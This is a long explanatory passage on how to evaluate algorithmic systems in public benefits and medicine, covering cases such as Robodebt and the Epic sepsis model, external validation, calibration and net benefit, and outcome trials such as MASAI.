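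The state courts halted the algorithm because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists lack of notice as one of several claims that can be brought against such systems, along with due process and disability discrimination. A ruling on notice does not settle whether the formula measures need, since a state can give proper notice and adopt the same bad formula again.

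### What 71 lawsuits have in common

Calo and Citron write that programmers have embedded wrong rules in benefit systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose. *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, by Gules-Guctas, traces the sources of such errors through 71 federal and state court dockets, the files of lawsuits challenging decisions that relied on algorithms in American disability, unemployment and food assistance programmes. The study found that results departed from the law when something went wrong in translating statutory requirements into code. The causes it identifies are flawed data, poor design choices and inherent limits on what a system can do.

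Welfare fraud generally means an intentional misrepresentation, but Gilman reports that Michigan's MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. A mismatch between an employer's records and a claimant's form can show that somebody made an error, but neither document records what the claimant intended. The system therefore had no data on what separates fraud from a mistake, and more training data of the same kind would not have supplied it.

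Lawsuits are a skewed sample because somebody has to notice the error, find a lawyer and persist, which many benefit claimants cannot do. Court files also contain unproven allegations. The 71 cases therefore give no estimate of how often these systems fail, and they probably leave out errors too small or obscure to sue over. They are better evidence of how failures happen. Gules-Guctas concludes that agencies need joint legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after the event. This seems right, given that the lawyers in Australia had spotted the flaw before the scheme began.

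### Copying past decisions

A developer can avoid defining need or entitlement by training a model to copy what staff decided before. The claim that such a system is accurate because it reproduces past decisions rests on four premises:

1. On cases it did not learn from, the system agrees with what staff decided.
2. Staff judged those cases correctly, without a consistent bias.
3. The cases in the records resemble the ones the system will handle.
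4. The decisions were lawful.

A developer can directly test how often the system agrees with staff, but high agreement leaves its accuracy uncertain. Suppose staff got 90% of their yes-or-no decisions right and the system agrees with 95% of their decisions. The system could be right in anywhere from 85% to 95% of cases, depending on whether it disagrees with staff when they were right or when they were wrong. If most cases are routine, it could also reach 95% agreement while getting nearly all the difficult ones wrong.

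The assumption that staff judged without bias is false if they consistently gave one group less than it needed. The care-management score was trained on spending rather than on recorded judgements of need, but spending partly results from doctors' decisions about whom to test, refer and treat. A model trained directly on those referrals would have reproduced the same gap between need and care.

Records also omit some people's outcomes. A hospital has biopsy results only for patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy, and fraud labels from past investigations cover only the people an agency chose to investigate. A model can match every recorded outcome and still be unreliable for people who were never tested or investigated.

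In Robodebt, the choice of whose decisions to copy would have mattered more than the choice of model. A model trained in 2018 on the department's debt decisions could have predicted new debts almost perfectly, but those based on averaging would have been unlawful, like the originals. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, so its decisions would have been a better source of correct answers.

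Defenders can reply that human decisions have all these faults too. Doctors and caseworkers learn from earlier cases, have their own prejudices and sometimes misread the law, so it's unfair to reject software for failing a standard that no office meets. The evidence from the care-management programme partly supports them. Doctors had extra information about patients and could use their own judgement, but 19.2% of the people who joined were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking patients at random within each band of scores. That difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

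This reply works as a comparison. If the alternative is an equally biased office, the system may be no worse, and a developer can change a model's target far more easily than a manager can change the habits of hundreds of staff. But "no worse than before" is a weaker claim than "accurate", and an agency should not advertise accuracy when it means only that the system is no worse. The reply also leaves out scale. Caseworkers misread a rule in different ways, and some read it correctly, whereas a wrong line of code applies to every case that reaches it.

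### The evidence a deployer should hold

Before using a system, a hospital or agency should have a document that starts with the legal or clinical criterion, names the data field that represents it, and explains how the system gets from that field to its output. For Robodebt, the criterion was income earned in each fortnight but the field was income for the whole year, so the agency would have had to explain the difference. For the care-management score, the hospital would have had to explain why last year's claims and next year's bills were a fair measure of illness in patients who have trouble getting treatment.

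The document should also record why a system is suitable at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) advises organisations against using an algorithm where it does not suit the situation.

The deployer then needs test cases with known correct answers. For a benefits formula, people who know the law and did not write the code should work out the answers by hand. They should include awkward cases, such as a casual worker, a student, or someone who changed jobs halfway through a fortnight. The invented claimant above would have revealed the flaw in averaging. In Arkansas, a few test cases describing people with diabetes or cerebral palsy might have revealed the coding mistakes before anyone lost care. The agency can also check its results against independent software. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing policy rules as code* describes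 PolicyEngine, an open-source program that lets anyone calculate taxes and benefits under current law. If PolicyEngine and the agency's system give different results for an invented household, at least one applies the law incorrectly, and the agency can find out which.

Clinical need can't be calculated from legal rules, but a hospital can ask clinicians to rank a sample of patients by need from their full records, without seeing the scores, and then compare that ranking with the scores. It should also check whether patients with equal scores are equally ill, using laboratory results as well as diagnoses and bills. The clinicians will disagree about some patients, and the hospital should record those disagreements because they help show how precisely the score can measure need.

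Sometimes no suitable data field exists, as with a claimant's intention in a fraud case. The agency should record this too, and use the system only to select cases for a person to investigate.

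## Validation outside the place of development

A system with the right target can still fail in a new place. The developer builds it from the records of particular hospitals or claimants, and good accuracy for them is weak evidence of good accuracy for others. External validation tests the finished system on people, places or periods that were not in the data used to build it.

### Kinds of validation

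Internal validation tests a model on the same population that supplied its development data. The developer holds back some cases, or repeatedly refits the model on random resamples. This can reveal overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its sample. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* treats internal validation as the minimum requirement. Internal validation cannot show how well the model will perform at another hospital.

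Temporal validation uses later patients from the same place, so it can show whether a model still works after changes in patients, staff and record-keeping. The same review rates it as a weak form of external validation. Geographic validation tests the model in other hospitals, regions or countries, and can reveal that it depends on one hospital's practices. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds domain validation, which tests the model on a different type of patient, such as children when the developer used data from adults. In local validation, a deployer tests the system on its own population before use, and only this shows how the system performs on the people it will score.

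A multi-hospital study doesn't necessarily provide external validation. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of tools that predict difficult gallbladder operations, found studies that pooled patients from several hospitals and then split them at random into development and test groups. The review counted these studies as internal validation because both groups came from the same hospitals.

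AI developers often use "validation" to refer to the data on which they tune a model, while the FDA reserves the word for evidence that the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use. A hospital told that a product has been "validated" should ask which meaning the supplier intends, and where and when the test took place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that even a good external result does not make a model "externally valid" in general, and that researchers should keep testing across many places and over time.

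### The same system where disease is rarer

The example in the first section had 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease. Suppose another hospital installs the same system, but only 10 of its 1,000 patients have the disease. Sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises a flag | 8 true positives | 99 false alarms | 107 |
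| System raises no flag | 2 misses | 891 true negatives | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Now 8 of 107 flags are right, about 7%, compared with 47% at the first hospital. More accurate software would only partly help. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening the public for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have. Even with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

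### Discrimination, calibration and net benefit

Discrimination is how well the scores separate people with the condition from people without it. The usual measure is the AUROC. To calculate it, researchers take every possible pair of one person with the condition and one without, and count how often the first has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

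The first hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. If the only scores are "flag" and "no flag", 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs are in the right order and 23,400 are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.85. The second hospital's AUROC is also 0.85, so a supplier could truthfully quote the same figure to both, although more than nine in ten flags at the second are false alarms.

Calibration is agreement between predicted chances and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% chance, about 20 of them have the condition. Researchers usually check this with two regressions on the test data. Both use the logit of a chance p, which is the natural logarithm of its odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

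Calibration intercept a: logit(observed chance) = a + logit(predicted chance)

Calibration slope b: logit(observed chance) = constant + b × logit(predicted chance)

The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* explains that a negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. A model calibrated at the first hospital would have an intercept of about −2.4 at the second, because the odds of disease there are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9. All its predicted odds would be eleven times too high, so a predicted chance of 47% should be about 7%.

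A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, often because of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and a constant of zero, people with a predicted chance of 90% would really have a 75% chance, and people with a predicted 10% would have 25%.

Some scores are not probabilities. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* warns that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

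Net benefit puts true positives and false alarms on one scale. It needs a threshold probability, p_t, which is the lowest chance of disease at which staff would want to act. A ward willing to accept nine false alarms to find one case has a p_t of 10%. The formula, which *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* (2026) sets out for a model of children's risk of death, is:

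Net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)

N is the number of people tested. At the first hospital, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.07, equivalent to finding 70 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does flagging everybody at this prevalence and threshold.

At the second hospital the net benefit is 0.008 − 0.099 × 1/9 = −0.003, so a ward with those preferences would be better off without the system. If the ward would accept 20 false alarms per case, the net benefit rises to +0.003 and the system is worth having. Whether to use the system therefore depends on a judgement about patients and workload that the supplier can't make for the ward. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, concludes that a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit is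 not ready for clinical use.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

The example kept sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they also vary from place to place. One reason is case mix, meaning the range of patients and how ill they are. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of the Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the leg. Researchers developed the score on hospital outpatients, and it does not safely rule out clots in patients who see a family doctor.

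Case mix can also inflate a system's measured accuracy. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals, tested the second Epic sepsis model on 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Emergency visits that ended without admission made up 68% of encounters, and only 374 of those 135,163 patients met the study's main definition of sepsis. Most patients in this group were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, which raised the overall AUROC. A hospital that plans to use the score on its wards should look for results from that setting.

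Hospitals also use different scanners and take blood tests at different points in a visit. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that such measurement differences between the test setting and the place of use substantially affected predictions.

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the disease in the development data but has nothing to do with the body. The FDA gives two examples: all the patients with the disease were scanned on the same machine, or the photographs of melanoma included a ruler. If the test images contain the same rulers, the model will look accurate. Adding thousands more such images won't expose the problem, but images from a clinic that doesn't use rulers might.

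Finally, hospitals and researchers define the outcome differently. Mass General Brigham applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and scores. The share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A supplier and a hospital can therefore honestly report different figures for the same model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported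 an AUROC of 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases the model caught. The model identified only 183 patients who had not received them, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

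Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from different definitions of sepsis. One Michigan researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Billing codes also don't record the hour sepsis began, so they can't be used on their own to check whether the model gave the early warning hospitals had bought it for.

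University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarises a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system, which tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered, a problem that a validation study can miss if it ignores when predictions were made.

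Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model's first version lacked meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that that version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations, and tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays.

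Wong and colleagues ran both versions at the same four health systems, and the second performed better at every site and every threshold.

| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed by the study) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the study) | 13–26% |
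| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| 31,951 hospital stays | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The evaluations in the table used different thresholds and definitions, so their results can't be ranked against each other. But in every evaluation, most flags were wrong, even when the AUROC was near 0.9.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But at Mass General Brigham, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although it did not drop when researchers used the first culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff.

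The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth and worse at the other two sites, both specialist centres. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because most sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while the specialist centres had more complex patients who more often developed sepsis later in their stay. A hospital can use this pattern to guess how well the model will perform there, but not to set a threshold.

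The four-site study tested a model that was already in use, which limits what another hospital can conclude from the results. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert could help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers thought this effect was probably small because sepsis rates did not change and the sites had already used alerts from the old model. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem through shadow deployment, in which the system scores current patients but clinicians don't see the output. The four sites couldn't do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

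The other limit is that each hospital retrained the model, so the study tested four different models and could not measure how the product performs without retraining. A fifth hospital that retrains the product will have a model that nobody has tested. This is a strong argument for local validation of any product that the customer adapts.

### What regulators and journals ask for

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance describing the evidence it wants from developers. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), states that the draft is not final or for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal year 2026 (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026,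 *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Under the draft, test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and developers should not have access to them. The FDA generally considers a single test site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It is wary of heavy reliance on foreign data because patients and medical practice abroad may differ.

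Developers should also plan their analysis and define success in advance. They should report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. These subgroup results need not be statistically conclusive unless the developer makes a specific claim about a group. The people who decide whether each patient truly had the condition should not see the device's output. This guards against the circular labelling that can occur with live sepsis alerts.

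These requests are sensible, and a hospital could put them in a contract without waiting for the final guidance. But testing at three good sites would not have shown Michigan that it needed a much lower threshold than Emory. The draft covers what a developer should show a regulator, so it leaves open what threshold a particular hospital needs.

Researchers have their own standards for reporting and judging studies. TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper on a prediction model should report, including the source of the data, the definition of the outcome and the model's performance. The 2026 sepsis studies by Wong and colleagues and by Mass General Brigham both followed it. STARD-AI is the equivalent checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of software that reads scans. Readers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study's choice of participants, inputs, outcomes and analysis could have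 biased its results, and whether the findings apply to their own setting.

None of these checklists sets a minimum level of performance for a model. A study can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still report a useless model, because the checklist only covers how fully the study is reported. A hospital without a statistician could still ask a supplier for a completed checklist and follow up on any blank entries.

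### How many cases a study needs

The size of a validation study depends mainly on how many people in it have the condition. Sensitivity is a proportion of those people, so healthy patients add nothing to its precision. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly this many people with the condition:

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 246 people with the disease. To find them, the hospital must test about 2,460 patients at 10% prevalence, or about 24,600 at 1% prevalence. The hospital in the table above had only 10 patients with the disease. Catching 8 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity between about 44% and 97%.

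Checking calibration, or how closely predicted risks match observed risks, usually requires a large sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 small studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. Many of these studies would have wrongly suggested that the model needed correcting.

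A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues accept these numbers as a starting point, but recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. For the covid-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives required sample sizes of 347 patients for the AUROC, 423 for the overall balance between predicted and observed cases, and 949 for the calibration slope. Estimating all three therefore requires 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate.

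### External validation in a benefits system

For a benefits system, external validation would mean testing it on claims from other periods, offices or groups of claimants. The correct answers used in the test should come from someone other than the staff whose decisions trained the model. A national agency usually can't use another country's claims, because the rules differ, but it can train a model on some regions and test it on the rest, or train on one year and test on the next. A recession or rule change can bring in claimants unlike any in the development data, much as a new scanner or ward can change the data a medical model receives.

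The DWP's model for benefit advances already meets some of these conditions. The department uses a random control sample and hides the flags from caseworkers, which makes its test cleaner in that respect than a study of live sepsis alerts. The test's weakness is that it still treats caseworkers' own decisions as the correct answers. Independent reviewers could make their own decisions on a sample of the same requests, using the full file, and the department could publish how often they agreed with its staff.

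The VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that ranks homeless people for housing, is better suited to geographic validation because many American cities have used it. Each city could compare people's scores with their health and shelter records to see whether the people in most danger score highest.

A written formula such as Australia's needs a different test. The calculation is the same everywhere, but it uses answers recorded by assessors, and one may record "some help" with washing where another would record "full help". The agency could send two assessors separately to the same people in several regions and compare the resulting funding classes. If a person's class depends on which assessor visited, the formula is unreliable, even if it follows the law exactly.

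Agencies rarely do any of this, and the main obstacles are institutional. Regulators ask companies that want to sell a diagnostic device for outside data, but an agency that builds its own model has no such regulator and no customer. Outside researchers can't easily get access to claims, and agencies worry that disclosing details will help fraudsters. There is also a technical difficulty, because outcomes are missing for claims that were never investigated, but random checks largely solve it.

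### Small hospitals and agencies

Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system validate the sepsis model on its own patients, and note that hospitals often adopt such tools without doing so. The obvious objection to requiring this is that small hospitals lack the data and staff.

Figures from Mass General Brigham show how serious the data problem is. Two of its nine hospitals are critical access hospitals, an American category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, with 102 sepsis cases under the broadest of the three definitions and 19 under the narrowest. If the cases were split evenly, each hospital would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases under the broadest definition and almost five years under the narrowest, by which time the supplier might well have replaced the model.

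Small hospitals treat too few patients with sepsis to measure the tool's accuracy precisely, and more money would not change that. A strict rule requiring local validation would therefore either keep the tool out of these hospitals or have them produce estimates too imprecise to be useful. The second outcome may be worse, because people could mistake a certificate based on eight correct results in ten cases for reliable evidence.

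One proposed answer is a shared test set. A public body would collect cases from many small hospitals, keep them away from developers, and run each product on them. This would cost little per product and let hospitals compare suppliers. However, it would not test a hospital's own data feed, so it would not show how often blood counts there arrive too late for the sepsis model, the problem that affected so many patients at Michigan. A shared set is also of little use for a model that each hospital retrains, and developers who can submit repeatedly will learn to tune their products to it.

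The alternative is a regional service, with one team validating systems for many hospitals. Mass General Brigham did roughly this when it evaluated its two smallest hospitals alongside its academic centres. Separate organisations can do it too. In the four-site study, each health system analysed its own patients in the same way and shared only the results, not patient records. A regional service is the better answer because it uses each hospital's real data and spreads the cost of the statisticians. An independent rural hospital would still need someone to pay for its membership, most likely a state health department.

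Every hospital should do the checks that don't need many cases. Staff can confirm that each input reaches the model correctly and on time, then run the system in shadow deployment for a month. Each of the two small hospitals had about 33 encounters a day, so a month would provide about 1,000. That is enough for staff to count the patients the system would flag and for a clinician to read their records. The estimate of sensitivity would have to come from regional data.

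It is reasonable to require local validation everywhere if the amount required depends on a hospital's caseload. Michigan recorded more than 1,300 sepsis cases in four months, so it can do a full study. A hospital with 50 cases in six months can check its inputs and alerts and rely on neighbouring hospitals for the rest. A hospital that can't do even these checks would probably not notice if the system failed later.

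Pooling should be easier for small benefit offices than for hospitals, because counties in the same state apply largely the same rules to the same forms. The state could draw a random sample of claims from all its counties, pay independent reviewers to decide them, and send each county the statewide error rates and the number of flags in its own office.

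## Evidence that using the system improves decisions and outcomes

A system can pass local validation without benefiting patients or claimants. Validation compares the system's outputs with the truth, but people benefit only if those outputs lead someone to make a better decision.

### From accuracy to benefit

To conclude that an accurate system is beneficial, a hospital or agency has to accept five premises:

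1. The system is accurate on the people it scores here.
2. Its output reaches the right person in time.
3. The output changes the decision, so staff would not have done the same thing anyway.
4. The changed decision leads to action that works.
5. The gains exceed the harm done by false alarms.

Local validation measures only how accurately the system flags patients. For a patient to benefit, the flag must also arrive in time and change the doctor's decision, and the resulting treatment must help. In the hospital example from the first section, the system correctly flags 80 of 100 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose three quarters of the correct flags, or 60, arrive in time, and doctors are already treating 36 of those patients. The flag then changes the decision for the other 24. If the treatment makes a difference to one in four of them, six patients benefit, and staff deal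 with 15 false alarms for each patient who benefits.

Delivering every flag on time would help two more patients without any change to the model, while raising the system's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would help less than one more.

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had this problem in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the system with the human graders in the national screening programme and found that it missed fewer patients who needed a referral. Google researchers then studied its use in 11 clinics and reported in 2020 that it had rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and slow internet connections delayed the grading of the rest. Patients without a grade had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day,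 even if their eyes were healthy. The second premise failed for these patients, so the model's accuracy did not help them.

The first Epic sepsis model had limited opportunity to improve treatment at Michigan, because doctors had already treated most of the sepsis patients it flagged.

### What each study design can rule out

Four common designs test progressively more of the five premises.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
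|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the system on past cases | The system can't tell affected people from others | Whether it works on live data |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on live cases and hide the output | Inputs arrive late or not at all; the output influences the outcome it predicts | Whether staff would act on it |
| Before-and-after study | Compare outcomes before and after staff start using it | Outcomes stayed the same after it arrived | Whether something else caused the change |
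| Randomised trial | Assign people, wards or offices by lot to use it or not | Other events, or differences between the groups, explain the result | Whether the result holds elsewhere or for a later version |

Before-and-after studies are popular because a hospital only has to switch the system on and keep recording outcomes, but they can be very misleading. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 die, a death rate of 20%. It then installs an alert, which prompts doctors to diagnose 25 additional, milder cases that would have recovered anyway. Now 20 of 125 patients die, so the death rate falls to 16% even though the alert hasn't extended anyone's life.

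Randomisation alone would not fix this, because the group with the alert would still have more mild diagnoses. The researchers would also need to count deaths among all admitted patients, diagnosed or not.

Evaluators must also decide what to randomise. If doctors see alerts for only half their patients, they may learn from the alerts and change how they treat the other half, which hides part of the effect. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this problem but requires more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

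A trial tests the premises together, so a disappointing result doesn't show which one failed. Researchers can find out if they also record when each output arrived, what staff had planned to do before seeing it and what they did next.

### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's decision summaries and searched for publications linked to those numbers. They also ran an automated search of the medical literature for device and company names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

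Researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve of the 34 had results posted in the trial register, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred (death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life, symptoms or the ability to function). Another 28 trials measured accuracy or another substitute for these outcomes, and three measured workflow. The researchers found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

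These figures probably understate the evidence. The researchers found registered trials only through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. However, they describe the 34 trials as prospective, although their table classifies four as retrospective. MedTech Dive reported an earlier count, made by a different method, of 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. Some products also hardly need an outcome trial. For example, software that measures organ volume can be useful if it is accurate and saves a radiologist ten minutes.

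The review shows that a hospital starting from the FDA's public file will rarely find out whether patients did better, though it does not show that the 1,354 devices are useless. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the incentives, arguing that a company that pays for a trial takes a risk for little return because investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices with or without outcome evidence.

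### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

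The researchers reported results in three stages. The first analysis covered 80,033 women and checked that the new method was not missing cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. In the second analysis, which covered all participants, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase, while the number of readings fell by 44%. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms needed only one reader.

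The third analysis, published in January 2026, covered the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the percentages from the trial paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

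| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a preset margin of 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding, while an expert panel called the reduction non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

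The table also shows that radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers overall. Two randomly assigned groups of almost the same size should have about the same number of cancers, and chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in fifty trials.

The extra cancers may be ones that AI found early and that will turn up in the standard group at the next screening. They may also reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which exposes women to treatment they don't need. The European panel favours early detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but the next screening round will be a better test. If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, sensitivity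 without them would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and about half the improvement would disappear.

Even on that pessimistic reading, the AI group did about as well as the standard group with far less work for radiologists, who are scarce. A retrospective test could not have established this benefit.

It is less certain how widely the result applies. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and it did not record race or ethnicity. The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

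The measured benefit of AI also depends on what it is compared with. MASAI's standard group had two readers per mammogram, but many screening programmes use one, and there AI adds work instead of replacing it. In a Korean study with single reading, readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI, the Korean study and a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. It advised against using the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

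### Conditional adoption in the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) sometimes adopts a technology while the evidence is incomplete. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, runs "early-use assessments" of products that could meet a national need. NICE can recommend a product for a fixed period while the company gathers evidence, then assess it again for routine use (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI*, 2026).

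Prostate scans are a good candidate. Demand for them has risen, specialist radiologists are in short supply, and hospitals usually read scans in the order they arrive because they can't tell which are urgent before reading them. Only 29% of the urological cancer referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis between October 2021 and June 2024 met the 28-day target.

In draft guidance published on 23 October 2026, NICE backed five products for two years: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. It wanted more research on two others, hProstate and mdprostate. The software highlights suspicious areas, but a radiologist still reviews each scan and makes the decision. NICE had planned to publish final guidance on 12 November, but Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described the guidance as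 a draft on 2 December.

During the two years, the companies must show how accurate their products are in real use. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, they must also report the effects on biopsy numbers, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' workload, and patient outcomes. This list covers most of the five premises, more than the FDA usually asks for.

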